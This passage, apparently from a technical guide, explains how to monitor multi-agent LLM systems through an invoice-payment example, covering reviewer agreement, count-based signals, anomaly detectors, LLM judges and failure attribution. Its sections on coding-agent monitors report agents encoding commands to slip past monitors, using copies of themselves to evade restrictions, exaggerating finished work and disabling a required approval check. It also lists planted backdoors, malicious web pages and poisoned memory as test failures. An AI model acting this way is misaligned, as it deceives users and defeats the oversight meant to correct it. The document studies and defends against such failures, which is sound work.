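In the two-reviewer table, reviewers A and B each flagged 20 of the 100 runs, so they would report the same failure rate and might never notice that only 10 of those runs were the same. A monitor that reproduced A's labels perfectly would have 100% recall and precision when measured against A's labels, but only 50% for each when measured against B's. It would catch 10 of the 20 runs that B considers failures, and the other 10 of its 20 alerts would be false alarms.

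The company can partly remedy this by having three people read each run and taking the majority label, or by asking narrower questions. Using three readers evens out differences in strictness but cuts the team's daily reading from 96 runs to 32. Narrower questions leave less to each reader's judgment. To answer "Did any agent make an unsupported claim?", readers must decide what counts as unsupported, but "Is the supplier in the matching agent's message the same as the supplier on the order?" requires little such judgment. Narrow questions are also easier to automate, but they cover less.

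Even when reviewers agree that a run failed, they may disagree about which agent and step caused it.

### Letting language models draft the list

If reading is slow and published lists of failure types don't fit, a language model could read the traces and write the list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that does this and comes partly from the team behind MAST. Its models first identify the subject matter, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble, such as loops, from a sample of traces. They then propose failure types for the whole system, for particular roles and for the subject matter, and remove duplicates and types that the traces don't support.

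The system then tests agreement by having four language models label five traces that were not used in the drafting stage. If their average kappa on broad areas of failure is below 0.75, or the list covers too few of the failures they find, the system merges, adds or renames types and tries again, for up to five rounds. This closely follows the human procedure, but no person has to label a trace.

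The results support the case against relying on one fixed list. Across six kinds of task, the average overlap between two lists was only 0.14, so about one in seven of the problem types in the combined lists appeared in both. Many of the differences were in detail, since the overlap rose to 0.50 when the comparison covered only general problems such as looping. A fixed list can still be useful. On 50 software repairs, an agent that checked its own work against MAST solved 34, compared with 35 for an agent that used a tailored list and 25 for one with no such checks.

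Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues say the agreement test shows only that models can apply a list consistently, not that the list is correct. To check correctness, they used 117 traces that four software engineers had already labelled with 20 hand-written categories. Using the tailored list, a panel of four models reached a kappa of 0.725 against the engineers on three broad areas, which is substantial agreement, but only about 0.34 on the 20 detailed categories. After one round of discussion, agreement between pairs of models was much higher, at 0.59 to 0.79 on the detailed labels. A company that checked only whether its models agreed would have thought the labels far more reliable than the engineers' judgement suggests.

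Some of that gap comes from translating one list into another, and detailed labelling is hard for people too. The broad result also depends on the procedure. When the models worked without discussion and without having to cite evidence for each label, kappa was 0.682 if one model's vote was enough to apply a label, but 0.307 if three of the four had to agree.

People therefore still have to label some traces themselves so that they have something to check the models against. They also have to decide which faults matter. In 85 attempts at 17 computing tasks, the successful attempts contained a median of three listed faults and the failed ones four, so finding a fault is weak evidence that a run went wrong. At the invoice company, someone who knows the business would have to decide that a repeated search is harmless but a mismatched supplier is a problem.

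The models can also only describe what is in the traces they receive. Lists drafted from as few as five traces helped improve a maths-solving system. But a random sample of 40 invoice runs would have only a 2% chance of including a serious failure. For the list to cover mistakes like the Hartwell payment, a person would probably have to find such a run and add it to the sample.

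## Signals that can be counted

The invoice company's reviewers can read 96 runs a day. A program can count the errors or messages in all 50,000 with little computation, because counting doesn't require judging what the text means. For the same reason, a count can reveal a failure only if the failure changes something countable, and the false match in the Hartwell run didn't.

Counts are better for finding broken tools, stuck agents and runaway costs. The company can collect these counts for each agent, each run and all its agents together.

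### Counts for one agent

Tool failures are calls that return an error or time out. A rise usually means someone changed a tool, a password expired or the agent has started sending malformed requests. The count misses calls that succeed but return the wrong thing, as the order search did. It can also fall because an agent has stopped using a tool, so the company should count successful calls too.

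Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write. Each is roughly three-quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. A confused agent tends to use more tokens, but so does an agent handling a long invoice.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026) measured how well countable signals distinguish failed runs from successful ones in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. Their agent served simulated airline and retail customers, and a run succeeded only if the database ended in the right state. They scored each signal by its AUROC, the chance that a random failed run has a higher value than a random successful one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The number of steps scored 0.72 and the length of the transcript scored 0.64. Tool errors scored 0.68 on a smaller set of runs.

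The scores also depended on the type of task. Transcript length scored 0.74 on airline tasks, where failing agents kept trying for a while before giving up. On retail tasks it scored 0.46, because failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so a rule that flagged long transcripts would have done worse than guessing. A company should therefore work out a separate normal range for each agent and type of task. The exact scores are uncertain, because only 64 of the 660 runs in the main test set succeeded.

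Repeated actions are a sign that an agent is stuck. A program can count identical actions in a row, or it can calculate the entropy of the agent's actions, which measures how varied they are:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the agent's actions that are of one type, and the sum covers all types. Suppose the matching agent takes eight actions, of which four are searches, two open an order, one compares prices and one reports the result. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits.

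| Eight actions | Entropy |
|---|---|
| Search, open, search, open, search, compare, search, report | 1.75 bits |
| Search seven times, then report | 0.54 bits |
| Search, open, compare, report, then the same four again | 2 bits |

The agent in the second row is probably stuck, and its entropy is low. The agent in the third row may be stuck too, but it has the highest entropy possible with four types of action, because the formula ignores order. Counting consecutive identical actions would also miss this loop, so the company would need a separate check for repeated blocks. Entropy also depends on the length of the sequence, since two actions can never give more than 1 bit. In the Hartwell run, the matching agent searched once and reported a match, as it does when the match is right.

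### Counts for one run

A trace shows how many times agents handed over work and how deeply the hand-overs were nested. In the Hartwell run, each agent called the next before finishing, so the four hand-overs were nested four deep. If one lead agent had called the other four in turn, there would still have been four hand-overs, but only one deep.

Depth helps catch agents that never stop. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe agents that keep delegating a task to new sub-agents, which delegate it again, until the software reaches a limit or times out. They also describe agents that stop before the work is done. A minimum number of hand-overs can catch some of those cases. At the invoice company, every paid invoice should have four hand-overs, so one with only three has skipped an agent. Systems in which a lead agent creates sub-agents as it goes have a usual range rather than a single correct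 number.

A run contains a loop when work returns to an agent that has already handled it. Some loops are useful, as it would have been if the policy agent had sent the Hartwell match back for a second look. The monitor should therefore count only returns in which nothing has changed, such as when an agent repeats the same message or search. Even then, it will sometimes flag an agent that is sensibly retrying a slow system.

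For time and cost, the extremes are more informative than the average. Suppose 50 runs a day, 0.1% of the total, get stuck and each uses 100 times the normal number of tokens. The daily bill rises by about 10%. Someone looking only at the average could attribute the increase to a week of long invoices, but a list of the ten most expensive runs would show the problem immediately. Neither measure would reveal a wrong payment made in the usual time and at the usual cost.

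### Counts for all the agents together

The broadest count is the number of messages. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe message storms, in which agents exhaust the system's resources by exchanging too many messages, so tasks slow down and then fail. The total also rises when more invoices arrive, so the company should divide it by the number of runs.

A table of senders and receivers is more specific than the totals. Five agents form 20 possible sender–receiver pairs, and the company's normal workflow uses four of them. A single message from the intake agent straight to the payment agent deserves an alert, even if the totals look normal, because that invoice skipped three agents. The table misses messages sent outside the recorded channels, such as a note in a database comment field. It also can't show whether a message between an expected pair is true.

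Messages can become concentrated on a few agents. To measure this, square each agent's share of the messages and add up the squares. Suppose the company runs ten copies of the policy agent. If each receives 10% of the messages, the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one receives 55% and the others 5% each, the sum is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equally busy copies that would be just as concentrated, which is ten in the first case and about three in the second. A shift from the first case to the second could come from a fault in how the software distributes work, or from something harmless, such as a restart of the other nine copies. A system with a lead agent is concentrated by design, so only a change in its concentration is informative.

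Errors that occur together can point to a shared cause. If the matching agent and the policy agent each have an error in 2% of runs, and the errors are unrelated, they should both have one in the same run 0.04% of the time, or in 20 runs a day. If the count is 400, the two agents may be using the same faulty database, or one may be passing on output that causes errors in the other. Invoices that are difficult for both agents would also raise the count. If all five agents run on the same model, they may also share a misunderstanding that produces no errors.

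Several agents stopping at once can signal a shared cause. Suppose a company has 100 agent processes, each of which stops unexpectedly about once a day. If the stops were unrelated, five would happen in the same clock minute less than once in a century. A lost connection, a bad software update or an instruction that spread among the agents could cause such a cluster. Planned maintenance could too, so the monitor needs the maintenance schedule. Counting stops would not detect a mistake that all the agents made while they kept running.

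### From a number to an alarm

Each of these numbers varies from hour to hour, so the company has to decide how much variation is too much. Suppose tool failures normally average 0.40 per run, and the hourly average has a standard deviation of 0.05. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the hourly average is more than three standard deviations above its mean, which in this case is anything above 0.55.

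A change to the supplier database then raises the average to 0.48, and it stays there. No hour reaches 0.55, even though the agents fail nearly 170 more times an hour.

A moving-average control chart is better at finding small, lasting changes. It combines each new hour with the average so far:

new average = 0.2 × this hour + 0.8 × previous average

The weight of 0.2 gradually reduces the influence of older hours. Averaging also smooths out random variation, so the limit can be tighter. For a weight w, the standard deviation of the moving average settles at the hourly standard deviation times √(w ÷ (2 − w)). Here it is 0.05 × √(0.2 ÷ 1.8), or about 0.017, so a limit three of these standard deviations above the mean is 0.45.

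| Hour after the change | Tool failures per run | Moving average | Above 0.45? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.400 | No |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.416 | No |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.429 | No |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.439 | No |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.447 | No |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.454 | Yes |

Real hourly values would scatter around 0.48, so the alarm might come somewhat earlier or later. The three-sigma rule would also fire eventually. If the scatter were normally distributed, about 8% of hours at the new level would exceed 0.55, and the average wait would be 12 hours. The three-sigma rule is still worth keeping for sudden spikes, because a single hour at 0.60 triggers it immediately but raises the moving average only to 0.44.

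The company has to estimate the standard deviation from its own records. With about 2,080 runs an hour, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.014 if failures were independent. The rest of the 0.05 standard deviation would come from changes in the work, such as harder invoices in the morning. Neighbouring hours then resemble each other, so the chart gives more false alarms than the formula implies.

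A change in workload can set off the alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose ordinary invoices average 0.3 tool failures each and scanned ones average 0.8. When 20% of invoices are scanned, the overall average is 0.40. If a large supplier switches to paper and scans rise to 36%, the average becomes 0.64 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the alarm sounds in the fifth hour although the agents are performing as before.

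Separate charts for scanned and ordinary invoices would solve this, but each extra chart adds false alarms. Fifty charts checked hourly make 1,200 checks a day, which would produce one or two false alarms a day with a three-sigma limit and normally distributed data.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

A control chart follows one number across many runs. It would miss a run in which every number is within its usual range but the combination is odd, such as a long answer after very few tool calls. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns the usual combinations from fault-free runs.

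LumiMAS logs seven kinds of event: the start and end of the application, the start and end of each agent's work, model calls, tool calls and errors. It uses these to calculate 35 features each time an agent works on a task. Seven concern timing, such as the longest gap between steps. Fourteen cover tools and tokens, and eight cover outputs and actions, including action entropy and repeated actions. The remaining six include input length and processing time per token.

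The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Solomon and colleagues trained it only on sound runs, more than 2,000 for each application, using the feature lists from each run in the order the agents worked. The network reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alert. They trained a second autoencoder on numerical representations of the agents' text, and a third that combined the compressed versions of both.

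Each test set contained 200 runs, half of them failures. Most of the failures were deliberate. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Failure | How it arose | Counts only: recall | Counts only: false-alarm rate | Combined: recall | Combined: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Agents answered or checked questions about a short text wrongly | 64% | 13% | 65% | 12% |
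| Bias | Agents gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions | 63% | 46% | 65% | 33% |
| Misinformation | The user's request contained planted false claims | 90% | 40% | 88% | 24% |
| Exhaustion | The request made an agent reply in an unreadable format | 100% | 40% | 100% | 24% |
| Backdoor | A hidden condition changed one agent's behaviour | 58% | 40% | 64% | 24% |
| Malicious web page | Planted instructions made an agent keep following links | 97% | 9% | 94% | 6% |
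| Poisoned memory | The agents' document store contained false information | 80% | 75% | 61% | 65% |

The counts were best at detecting the malicious web page, which made an agent repeat itself. They were close to useless on poisoned memory, where the agents did their normal work with false information. The combined detector was even worse there, flagging a larger share of the sound runs than of the poisoned ones. A version that merged the counts and the text before compression did better, with 82% recall and a 38% false-alarm rate.

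The hallucination result is surprisingly good for a failure of meaning. In that application, one agent answered a question, another checked the answer, and a third tried to infer the question from the answer. A wrong answer may have caused the later agents difficulty and made them work longer, which would show up in the counts. In the Hartwell run, the later agents had no such difficulty. The result also depended on the model. When Solomon and colleagues switched to o3-mini, whose logs were shorter, the combined detector's recall fell to 59% and its false-alarm rate rose to 38%.

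Across all seven failures, the combined detector averaged 77% recall and a 27% false-alarm rate, which would mean over 13,000 false alarms a day at the invoice company. Solomon and colleagues also had a language model review each flagged run and dismiss those it judged sound. In that test, average false-alarm rates fell from about 28% to 10%, but recall fell from 76% to 68%. The company would still have about 5,000 false alarms a day.

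The detector takes little computing time to run. It averaged 0.057 seconds per run, or about 48 minutes of computing for 50,000 runs a day. The fastest method that used a language model averaged 8.4 seconds per run, or 117 hours of computing for the same daily runs, and also used tokens. Training the combined detector took less than five minutes on a graphics processor, or 68 minutes on an ordinary processor.

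Keeping the detector up to date is harder. Adding a weather tool to a travel-planning application raised the false-alarm rate from 25% to 89%, because runs that used the tool no longer resembled the training data. Rewording an agent's instructions raised it only to 27%. After each major change, the company would need a new set of runs that it believed to be sound. A few rare failures among them would do little harm, but the detector could come to treat a mistake that appears in 5% of them as normal. Solomon and colleagues also used 100 known failures per application to choose the alarm threshold, so sound runs alone are not enough to set up the detector this way.

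### Whether newer detectors do better

Some 2026 results look better but come from different tests. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on agents that solved puzzles in simulated escape rooms. The software that generated each puzzle had the correct answer to every step, so it could label 17,180 agent actions automatically. About 20% of the actions were wrong.

The best detector, a standard machine-learning method called XGBoost, reached an AUROC of 0.88. It learned from labelled examples of both right and wrong actions, whereas LumiMAS's autoencoders learned only from sound runs. The best method that learned only from normal examples, as LumiMAS did, scored 0.70. These scores can't be compared directly with LumiMAS's because they are for single actions rather than whole runs.

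The invoice company would have serious difficulty collecting enough labelled failures to train detectors like these. The training data contained about 2,700 wrong actions. Reviewers reading 96 random runs a day would need more than 200 years to find that many serious failures. Complaints would speed this up, but only for the kinds of failure that suppliers notice. The detectors were also trained and tested on the same kinds of puzzle, so they might do worse on unfamiliar work.

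Errors at the start of a chain were generally harder to catch than similar errors on their own, with recall up to four percentage points lower. For errors in the middle of a chain, recall was up to 12 points higher. The lower recall at the start is a problem if the aim is to stop a payment, because the company most needs to catch the first mistake, like the false match in the Hartwell run. Choosing which puzzle to attempt next was the hardest kind of action to judge, with an average AUROC of 0.51, almost exactly chance.

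Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, labelled 4,275 examples from one multi-agent system and 894 from another. The two datasets would be a useful common test, but Ma, Hofmann and colleagues report that neither was publicly available.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how far the model's internal numbers were at each step from their average in successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. The score reached an AUROC of 0.79, well above that of transcript length. When they kept only runs without tool errors, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 0.72. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. They warn that most alerts would be false when failures are rare, and recommend using the score to choose which runs people read.

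### Measuring the group as a whole

All these detectors look for unusual runs or actions. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) instead tests whether a group of agents behaves as a group at all, by checking whether the group's current state predicts its future in a way that its members' separate states do not.

The test uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If V is a number describing the group and X₁ to Xₙ describe its n members, the score is:

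S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

Suppose two agents each check either the price or the supplier on every invoice. They alternate between doing different checks on one invoice and the same check on the next, but which check each agent does is otherwise random. Knowing whether they did different checks on this invoice tells you whether they will on the next, which provides 1 bit of information. Knowing what only one agent did tells you nothing about the next invoice. The score is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1 bit, so the pair has a pattern that neither agent shows alone. The pattern is also bad, because half the invoices get only one of the two checks.

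A negative score doesn't prove that agents aren't coordinating. If both agents always act alike and either one predicts the group's next state perfectly, the formula subtracts the same bit twice and gives 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

Riedl applied the test to a guessing game. Ten agents each named a number from 0 to 50, and the total had to match a hidden target. They couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjusted the same way, the total swung back and forth, so they had to adjust differently. Riedl ran 600 groups on GPT-4.1. A third had plain instructions, a third had a personality for each agent, and a third had personalities and an instruction to think about what the others might do.

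The scores were above chance when pooled across groups, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level, where chance alone should give about 5%. This seriously limits the test's use to a company, which has one system to test rather than 600. A related test of whether pairs of agents jointly predict their own next moves was significant in about 32% of groups.

The scores are also a poor guide to whether a group is doing well. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Groups did better when their members both shared information and contributed different information, but neither alone predicted success. Groups that fail play for longer, which gives patterns more time to develop, so Riedl compared only the first ten rounds when studying performance.

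To use the test, a company needs to record a number for each agent and one for the whole group at each of many time steps. Riedl reduced each number to "high" or "low" because the records were short. Even so, ten agents and one group outcome have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations, far too many to estimate from a short game, so some of the tests cover only pairs or trios.

The invoice company could count each agent's tool failures per hour, but it would also need a meaningful measure of the whole group, and it doesn't know how many wrong payments the group makes per hour. Its agents also work in a fixed order on the same invoices, so their failure counts would be linked even without coordination. Riedl dealt with a similar problem by shuffling the data and comparing the agents with simple programs that played without coordinating. The company would have to build its own version of that comparison.

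Riedl's evidence comes from this one game, not from a deployed system. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for wider use of such measures, but its discussion of groups of agents draws on the same experiment. How well the test would work as a monitor is still unknown.

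## Using language models to judge what agents did

The mistake in the Hartwell run was in the text, so no count could reveal it. A language-model judge can read that text in every run, which four reviewers can't do. But the judge is the same kind of program as the agent that made the mistake, so the company needs to know how often the judge's labels are right before relying on them.

### Building a judge

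Most of the work goes into the instructions. If the company asks a model whether anything went wrong in a run, the model has to supply its own standard, and it may apply a different one to the next run. A useful criterion asks about one failure type and tells the model where to look. The company's reviewers have already defined a type called "unsupported match". They could write this criterion for the part of it that concerns suppliers:

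| Part of the criterion | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Did the matching agent report a match with an order from a different supplier? |
| Steps | Find the supplier's name on the invoice. Find the supplier's name in the search result, not in the agent's message. Compare them. |
| Exception | The company's database lists both names for one supplier. |
| Ignore | The agent's explanation of the difference, a similar price, or a later agent's approval. |
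| Severe if | The payment agent scheduled a transfer. |
| Missing records | Answer "cannot tell" and name the missing record. |

For the Hartwell run, a good judge would return something like this:

| Field | Output |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | The invoice is from Hartwell Supplies. Order 7731 belongs to Hartwell Services. The database does not link the two names. |
| Evidence | Span 4: "Hartwell Services, $4,200". Span 5: "Invoice matches order 7731". |
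| Unsupported match | Yes |
| Close call | No |
| Severity | Severe. Span 11 scheduled a transfer of $4,180. |

The order of the fields matters because a language model writes its output from beginning to end. Evidence can influence the label only if it comes first. Any reasoning written after the label could only justify a choice the model had already made.

The quotations let a reviewer check the label in seconds. An ordinary program can also catch invented evidence by confirming that the quoted words appear in spans 4 and 5, but it can't check whether those words support the label.

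The company also has to choose how much of the trace the judge reads. A judge that read only the messages between agents would see a consistent account of order 7731. But the 400 kilobytes of text in an invoice run come to about 100,000 tokens, so reading every run in full would take 5 billion tokens a day and cost $5,000 at $1 per million tokens. To check the supplier criterion, the judge needs only the invoice, the search result, the agent's message and a database entry. If those come to 2,000 tokens per run, the daily cost is $100, but the judge will miss every mistake elsewhere in the run.

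Next, the company compares the judge's labels with its reviewers' on runs that nobody used while writing the criterion. Suppose the reviewers collect 60 runs with a confirmed unsupported match and 140 without one. The judge flags 48 of the 60 and 7 of the 140, so its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. With only 60 failures, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 68% to 88%.

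The reviewers should read all 12 misses and 7 false alarms to see which part of the criterion needs rewriting. After a rewrite, they need to test the judge on fresh runs. They also need to repeat the test whenever the company switches to a new version of the judge's model. If most of the 60 failures came from supplier complaints, the 80% applies to failures that suppliers notice, and the company needs a separate estimate of how many other failures the judge misses.

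### Two judges on real coding work

OpenAI uses a language-model judge to monitor the coding agents its staff use. By March 2026, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of runs. The judge was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. Its input included everything an agent received and did, along with the agent's tool calls and chain of thought. The system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

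About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts over five months, or about seven a day, which a small team can read properly. In many of these, OpenAI's staff had provoked the behaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. Higher-severity cases went to people within 30 minutes, and members of OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed the moderate alerts.

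Some of the agents had encoded commands in forms monitors might not recognise, or called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions. Others had tried to upload files to the public internet. The language model judge reviewed these runs after they had finished. A faster judge could eventually check an action before the agent takes it, which the invoice company would need in order to stop a transfer.

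OpenAI reported that the judge flagged every interaction that employees had reported, and others that they hadn't. This is encouraging, but it can't show how much the judge misses, because the employees and the judge could both overlook the same subtle misbehaviour. A harder test would plant misbehaviour designed to avoid detection. The figures also end four months before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

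A 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions used judges to measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Most evaluations of such behaviour use invented scenarios, which an agent may recognise as tests. The sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and from the researchers' own use of coding agents. They looked for two behaviours:

- Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete, or better tested, than the record supports. In one session, a broken tool returned 16 empty answers to questions meant for the user. The agent invented an answer to each and saved them all as the user's decisions.
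- Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission. In one session, a project required a second person's approval before new code joined the main version. The agent switched off the requirement, added its code and switched the requirement back on.

The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into use.

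The researchers checked these labels in several stages. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, drafted each set of instructions from a short description and some annotated examples, and the researchers edited the draft. They ran the instructions on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had labelled severe, and compared its labels with a small set of their own. Then GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reviewed every severe case. It argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the label. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the instructions again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5, so a different company's model reviewed its labels.

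This procedure is good at removing false alarms from the severe cases, but it does much less to find severe cases the judge missed, because the second model never checked the sessions the judge had passed. The judge was also instructed to treat a case as not severe when the evidence was unclear. Both choices probably make the percentages for these sessions too low.

The percentages may not apply to coding agents in general. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions contained unusually many review rules for agents to break. Many other sessions had no check to evade.

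Omissions were also hard to label. If an agent says that tests passed when they failed, the judge needs only the claim and the test result. But if an agent says that work is ready without having run a required review, the judge has to read the whole session to confirm that the review is missing. The researchers decided not to measure laziness, partly for this reason.

The study's 2% is at least 200 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts, which was no more than 1 in 10,000 runs. The two judges used different definitions and thresholds, and either could have produced a very different number from the same sessions, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved 200 times better. A company can compare its own judge's rate from month to month if it keeps the instructions and the model fixed, but comparisons with another company's rate mean little.

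### Finding the agent and the step

When several agents work on a task and it fails, somebody has to find out which agent caused the failure before they can fix it, which is called failure attribution. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were answering questions requiring web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, identifying the agent and step responsible.

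Their definition relies on an imagined correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run τ, let τ(i,t) be the same run with agent i's action at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The error is decisive if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several errors are decisive, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the Hartwell run, either a correct message from the matching agent in span 5 or a refusal by the approval agent in span 9 would have prevented the payment. Span 5 came first, so this definition assigns the failure to the matching agent.

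Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as the judge: having it read the whole log at once, having it read one step at a time until it found a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over automatically built and hand-built systems and over tests with and without the correct answer to the original question.

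| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for finding the step was barely better than guessing, and reading the whole log was worse. On the hand-built system, though, the whole-log method came within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases. The methods were more useful for a group of failures than for a single failure. All three correctly identified which agent in that system caused the most failures, so an operator could use them to decide which agent to improve first.

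Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, because of this missing information, at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably. The paper introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems, with a complete record of each agent's instructions, inputs and outputs. One of the three systems is a single agent whose planning and tool-using parts count as separate components.

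Experts labelled these failures separately before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa), was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. So even with full records, people do not always choose the same step.

Given the correct answer to the original task, the best judge that worked from the records alone, looking up parts of the trace as needed, found the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without that answer, which a deployed system rarely has, it found the agent in 59.1% and the step in 26.1%. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to about 54% for the agent and 17% for the step, even for a judge given the correct answer. This is direct evidence for storing what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

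Letting a judge rerun the system from a suspected step with a correction raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a fairly small gain for the extra work. The invoice company could do the same with a copy of its system that can't make payments.

Chen and colleagues define the cause differently from Zhang and colleagues. If a later agent is responsible for catching an earlier agent's mistake and doesn't, they assign the failure to the later agent, at the step where it should have caught the mistake. By this definition, the cause of the Hartwell payment moves from span 5 to span 9 if the approval agent's instructions tell it to compare the supplier's name on the invoice with the name on the order. If the instructions don't mention names, the cause stays at span 5. The company therefore has to decide which agent checks what before a person or a model can identify which agent failed.

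#### Asking the agents themselves

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) has the agents that did the work find the cause of a failure. After a run, each agent reviews its part of the log, writes a report on itself and the others, and votes privately on which components failed. In the full procedure, the agents also read one another's reports and question one another before voting.

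The researchers compared this with a single judge running on the same model. On 121 failures from Who&When, the full procedure found the right agent in 50% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, and the single judge in 31% to 41%. They also planted faults in a simulated trading firm with 12 agents and very long logs, and varied what the agents did before voting. The table shows how often each method identified the planted fault.

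| Method | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge reads everything | 54% | 33% | 40% |
| Agents vote from their logs | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| Agents write their own reports, then vote | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Agents also read everyone's reports | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| Agents also question one another | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Reading the other reports made the agents' votes much less accurate. The trading data contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated later than the simulated day, and most of the reports mentioned it. After reading them, many agents also voted for the analyst who had used those results. They often still named the real culprit, but the innocent analyst now had as much support. When the agents questioned one another, some of this agreement broke up, but their votes were still not as accurate as when they voted separately.

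The comparison favours voting in one respect, because the vote count keeps exactly as many suspects as there were faults, a number a company wouldn't know, whereas the single judge returned its own list. In a simulated rehabilitation clinic, the full procedure identified the exact combination of faults in at most 29% of the runs that had several at once.

The invoice company could use the separate-report version on disputed payments. Five agents would each read the run and write a report, and none should see the others' reports before writing its own. The company could afford this for a few dozen runs a day.

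#### Training a model to find the step

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the trace to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and uses the numbers the model computes internally while reading each step, rather than the model's written judgment. A smaller network, trained on failures with known causes, uses these numbers to rank the steps. The agents can run on any model, including a rented one, because a separate model reads the trace.

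The table compares ReCast's top-ranked step with the answer from GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model that read one step at a time.

| Test set | Random step | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast | ReCast's training failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built systems | 16% | 32% | 45% | Separate dataset |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 6% | 19% | 33% | Separate dataset |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 29% | 36% | Separate dataset |
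| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 16% | 27% | Separate dataset |
| AFTraj-2K | 11% | 54% | 84% | Same benchmark |
| Who&When Pro | 26% | 64% | 91% | Same benchmark |

ReCast did far better on the two benchmarks that supplied the failures it was trained on than on the other four. Those two were also easier for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the training explains only part of the difference. On the other four, ReCast and every other method that Jin and colleagues tested, including several from 2026, were wrong more often than right.

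The separate training dataset contained 1,496 failures with labelled causes. The invoice company has far fewer, so the first four rows are a better guide to what it could expect. A ranking can still save a reviewer time. On Captain-Agent, whose traces average about 20 model calls, the right step was among ReCast's top five in 78% of failures.

### Easy labels and hard labels

Recognising a broad kind of failure ought to be easier than choosing between similar types. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* measured the difference. It used small OpenAI models to help build a list of failure types from 3,211 failed debates between agents, and people labelled 200 of the debates for comparison. It scored the automatic labels by F1, which combines precision and recall:

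F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score was 0.91 on the six broad categories and 0.84 on the detailed types. The human annotators also agreed less on the detailed types, where the overlap between their sets of labels fell from 0.82 to 0.73. On this evidence, automatic labelling loses only a little accuracy on detailed types. The loss was much larger in AdaMAST, which drafts its own list of failure types. Its models' kappa against software engineers' labels fell by more than half.

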